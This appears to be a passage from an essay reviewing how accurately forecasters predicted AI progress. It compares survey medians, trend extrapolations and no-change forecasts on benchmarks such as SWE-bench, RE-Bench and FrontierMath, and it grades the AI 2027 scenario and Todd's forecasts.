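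Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat either a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that changed slowly, which favoured the simple rules. The no-change rule's good overall score therefore isn't a reason to use it to forecast AI benchmarks.

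Hadshar records an argument between the teams that resembles the choice between zeroth-order and first-order forecasts. Some participants cited recent progress as a reason to expect advanced AI soon, and others replied that this relied too much on the recent past. Those impressed by recent progress have forecast the benchmarks more accurately so far.

Readers can find some errors in forecasts without waiting for an outcome. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070, because the later deadline includes all the earlier years.

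### Extrapolation against human judgment in 2025

Most contests compare people's final answers, so they can't measure how well a particular method works. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six extrapolation methods on 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. This imitates real forecasting because each prediction uses only results from earlier models.

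Predicting benchmark scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the leading models. Adding an intermediate measure of general ability, based on many benchmarks, reduced the error to 8.2 points. Using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, as the intermediate measure instead gave an error of 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena ratings for their real forecasts because nearly all leading models had them. They extended the ratings along a straight line and then converted them into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve.

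In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026 on three of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. These are their forecasts for systems tuned to get the best results, except on RE-Bench, for which they had no such data:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
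| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The extrapolation was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all three of its benchmarks, and slightly more accurate than the survey median on two. On the third, RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, the survey was almost exactly right and the extrapolation was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench data came from systems that nobody had tried hard to optimise, and that their method ignored the new reasoning models. They expected AI to match the experts around December 2026, and it did so about a year earlier. That date was inside their 95% range, but this is weak evidence for the forecast because the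 range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The survey's good result on FrontierMath may be partly due to luck. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the final score among forecasts made before o3's release, and about 10% above it among those made afterwards. Pooling the forecasts partly cancelled these errors. Progress was also somewhat faster than the table suggests, because the 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch, whose test of o3 gave about 18.7%.

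Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which the survey gave as the theoretical maximum. Others underestimated Cybench scores because they expected companies to avoid publishing high results that could alarm people. They would have done better to extend the existing trend.

### Forecasts that were too high

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than several groups of forecasters expected. Survey respondents expected rapid progress because many companies trained their models to do well on the test, and because benchmark scores often rise quickly once they start climbing. Their median forecast was 7 points too high. A forecast of no change from the starting score would have been 9 points too low, so the survey did slightly better. On the log-odds scale, the no-change forecast did slightly better, with an error of 0.51 compared with 0.55 for the survey. Forecasters and scorers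 should both choose the scale before seeing the result.

Respondents also expected the public to become more worried about AI. About 0.45% of Americans named computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem in 2024, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%. The outcome was 0.625%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Epoch AI cautions that respondents may simply have picked a small round number.

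According to Planned Obsolescence, AI experts surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language. When researchers repeated the survey in 2022, experts expected several language tasks to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it made many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026, after more data came in, raised this to about 75%.

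The results for individual predictions varied widely:

- SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. A no-change forecast would have missed by 2.5 points, and the scenario missed by 10.5.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had a company reaching that value in June.
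- AI's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve that the authors had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averaging within categories and then across them gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%. They considered the second method less informative. They were grading their own work, but they published the full list of predictions and results.

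A scenario is still more accurate than a no-change forecast if progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace. If the scenario predicts a rise of 100 units and the quantity rises by 65, the scenario is off by 35 and the no-change forecast is off by 65. A forecast that is too high beats a no-change forecast whenever the quantity moves more than half as far as predicted. SWE-bench scores rose only about a fifth as far as the scenario predicted, so a no-change forecast was more accurate there.

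Dividing the time to each event by the graded pace also adjusts the rest of the scenario. AI 2027 had AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period moves to 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it moves to 28 to 44 months, or August 2027 to December 2028. This first-order forecast assumes that the pace stays constant, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, without help from AI, slower growth in computing power and staff would reduce it.

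Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the leading company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

### Todd's review

Todd's October 2026 review covers 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including a panel that he joined in August 2025. These are some of the results:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
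|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

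The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, but only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

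Todd attributes his errors mainly to misreading low benchmark scores, a mistake the log-odds scale makes clear, and to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

Suppose a quantity had been doubling every seven months and now seems to double every three and a half. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to the end of 2026, the old trend gives an 8-fold increase and the new one a 64-fold increase. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 23-fold, which is wrong by a factor of 2.8 if either trend continues exactly. A forecaster unsure which trend will continue can still reasonably give the midpoint as a single best guess, with a range from 8-fold to 64-fold.

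Todd's explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the results. If growth had returned to its old pace, the halfway forecasts would have been too high, and the obvious lesson would have been to distrust short trends. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may also turn out too high. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

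### Overconfident ranges

The computer scientist Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked for ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Before any of the questions had an answer, he could already show that many of the ranges were too narrow. On how well AI would do in a programming contest, for example, no possible result fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the respondents will be wrong, when only a tenth should be. Respondents were free to give wider ranges, even 0% to 100%. Carlini found similar overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AI to transform everything and among people who thought it was a fad.

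Forecasters appear better calibrated in the AI Digest survey. Respondents could add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over all seven questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%. But only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges, and everyone answering a question faced the same outcome, so judging whether people's ranges are the right width takes many questions as well as many people. If revenue had grown threefold, for example, far more ranges would have contained the answer, without anyone having forecast more skilfully.

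### What the record can and can't show

The evidence that forecasters underestimated recent AI progress is strong because it comes from different groups using different questions, but it is harder to tell which methods caused the errors. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey, many said only that they had extrapolated previous trends, not which ones or how. A forecast that was too low could have come from assuming no change, drawing a straight line on the wrong scale or extending an old growth rate, and each mistake needs a different correction.

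A forecast is more useful when its method is published. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated AI's performance on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The best AI's Brier score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. At 0.015 a year, AI would close the gap in about 14 months, so the institute expected it to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

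In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that this means their scores were statistically indistinguishable. The extrapolation had predicted a date about four months too late. By contrast, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes median dates for AI to beat superforecasters of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Beating superforecasters is harder than matching them, so the comparison isn't exact. The extrapolation is also a single success, and the institute's wide range shows that it didn't expect to be so close.

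Nearly all of these results come from the same few years of unusually fast progress. A method that always predicted rapid growth would have scored well on most of the AI benchmarks, but it would have failed on hydrogen costs, and it would fail on AI if progress slowed. One good year is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but by March 2026 she thought her next forecast, of time horizons, was much too low.

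Forecasters who are right about what AI can do may still be wrong about politics. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 correctly predicted chatbots growing into agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. The essay was wrong that AI propaganda would surge and that the internet would split into separate ideological worlds. AI 2027 predicted that China would bring its AI companies' work under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

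Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI. In his view, extending a line on a logarithmic chart can't predict how voters will react to an accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate. A forecast of no change did well on public concern in 2025. But Nardo thinks AI politics was dormant until the middle of 2026, and if so, that result may be weak evidence that the same method will work in later years.

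Better records would make forecasts of AI easier to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, with separate scores for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Short deadlines matter because longer-range questions can take years to resolve. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 of 111 questions in a tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023. Organisers could also ask every participant for a starting value with its date, a scale, a trend window and any adjustment, so that they can score the methods as well as the people. They could publish the no-change and constant-rate forecasts before the outcome is known.
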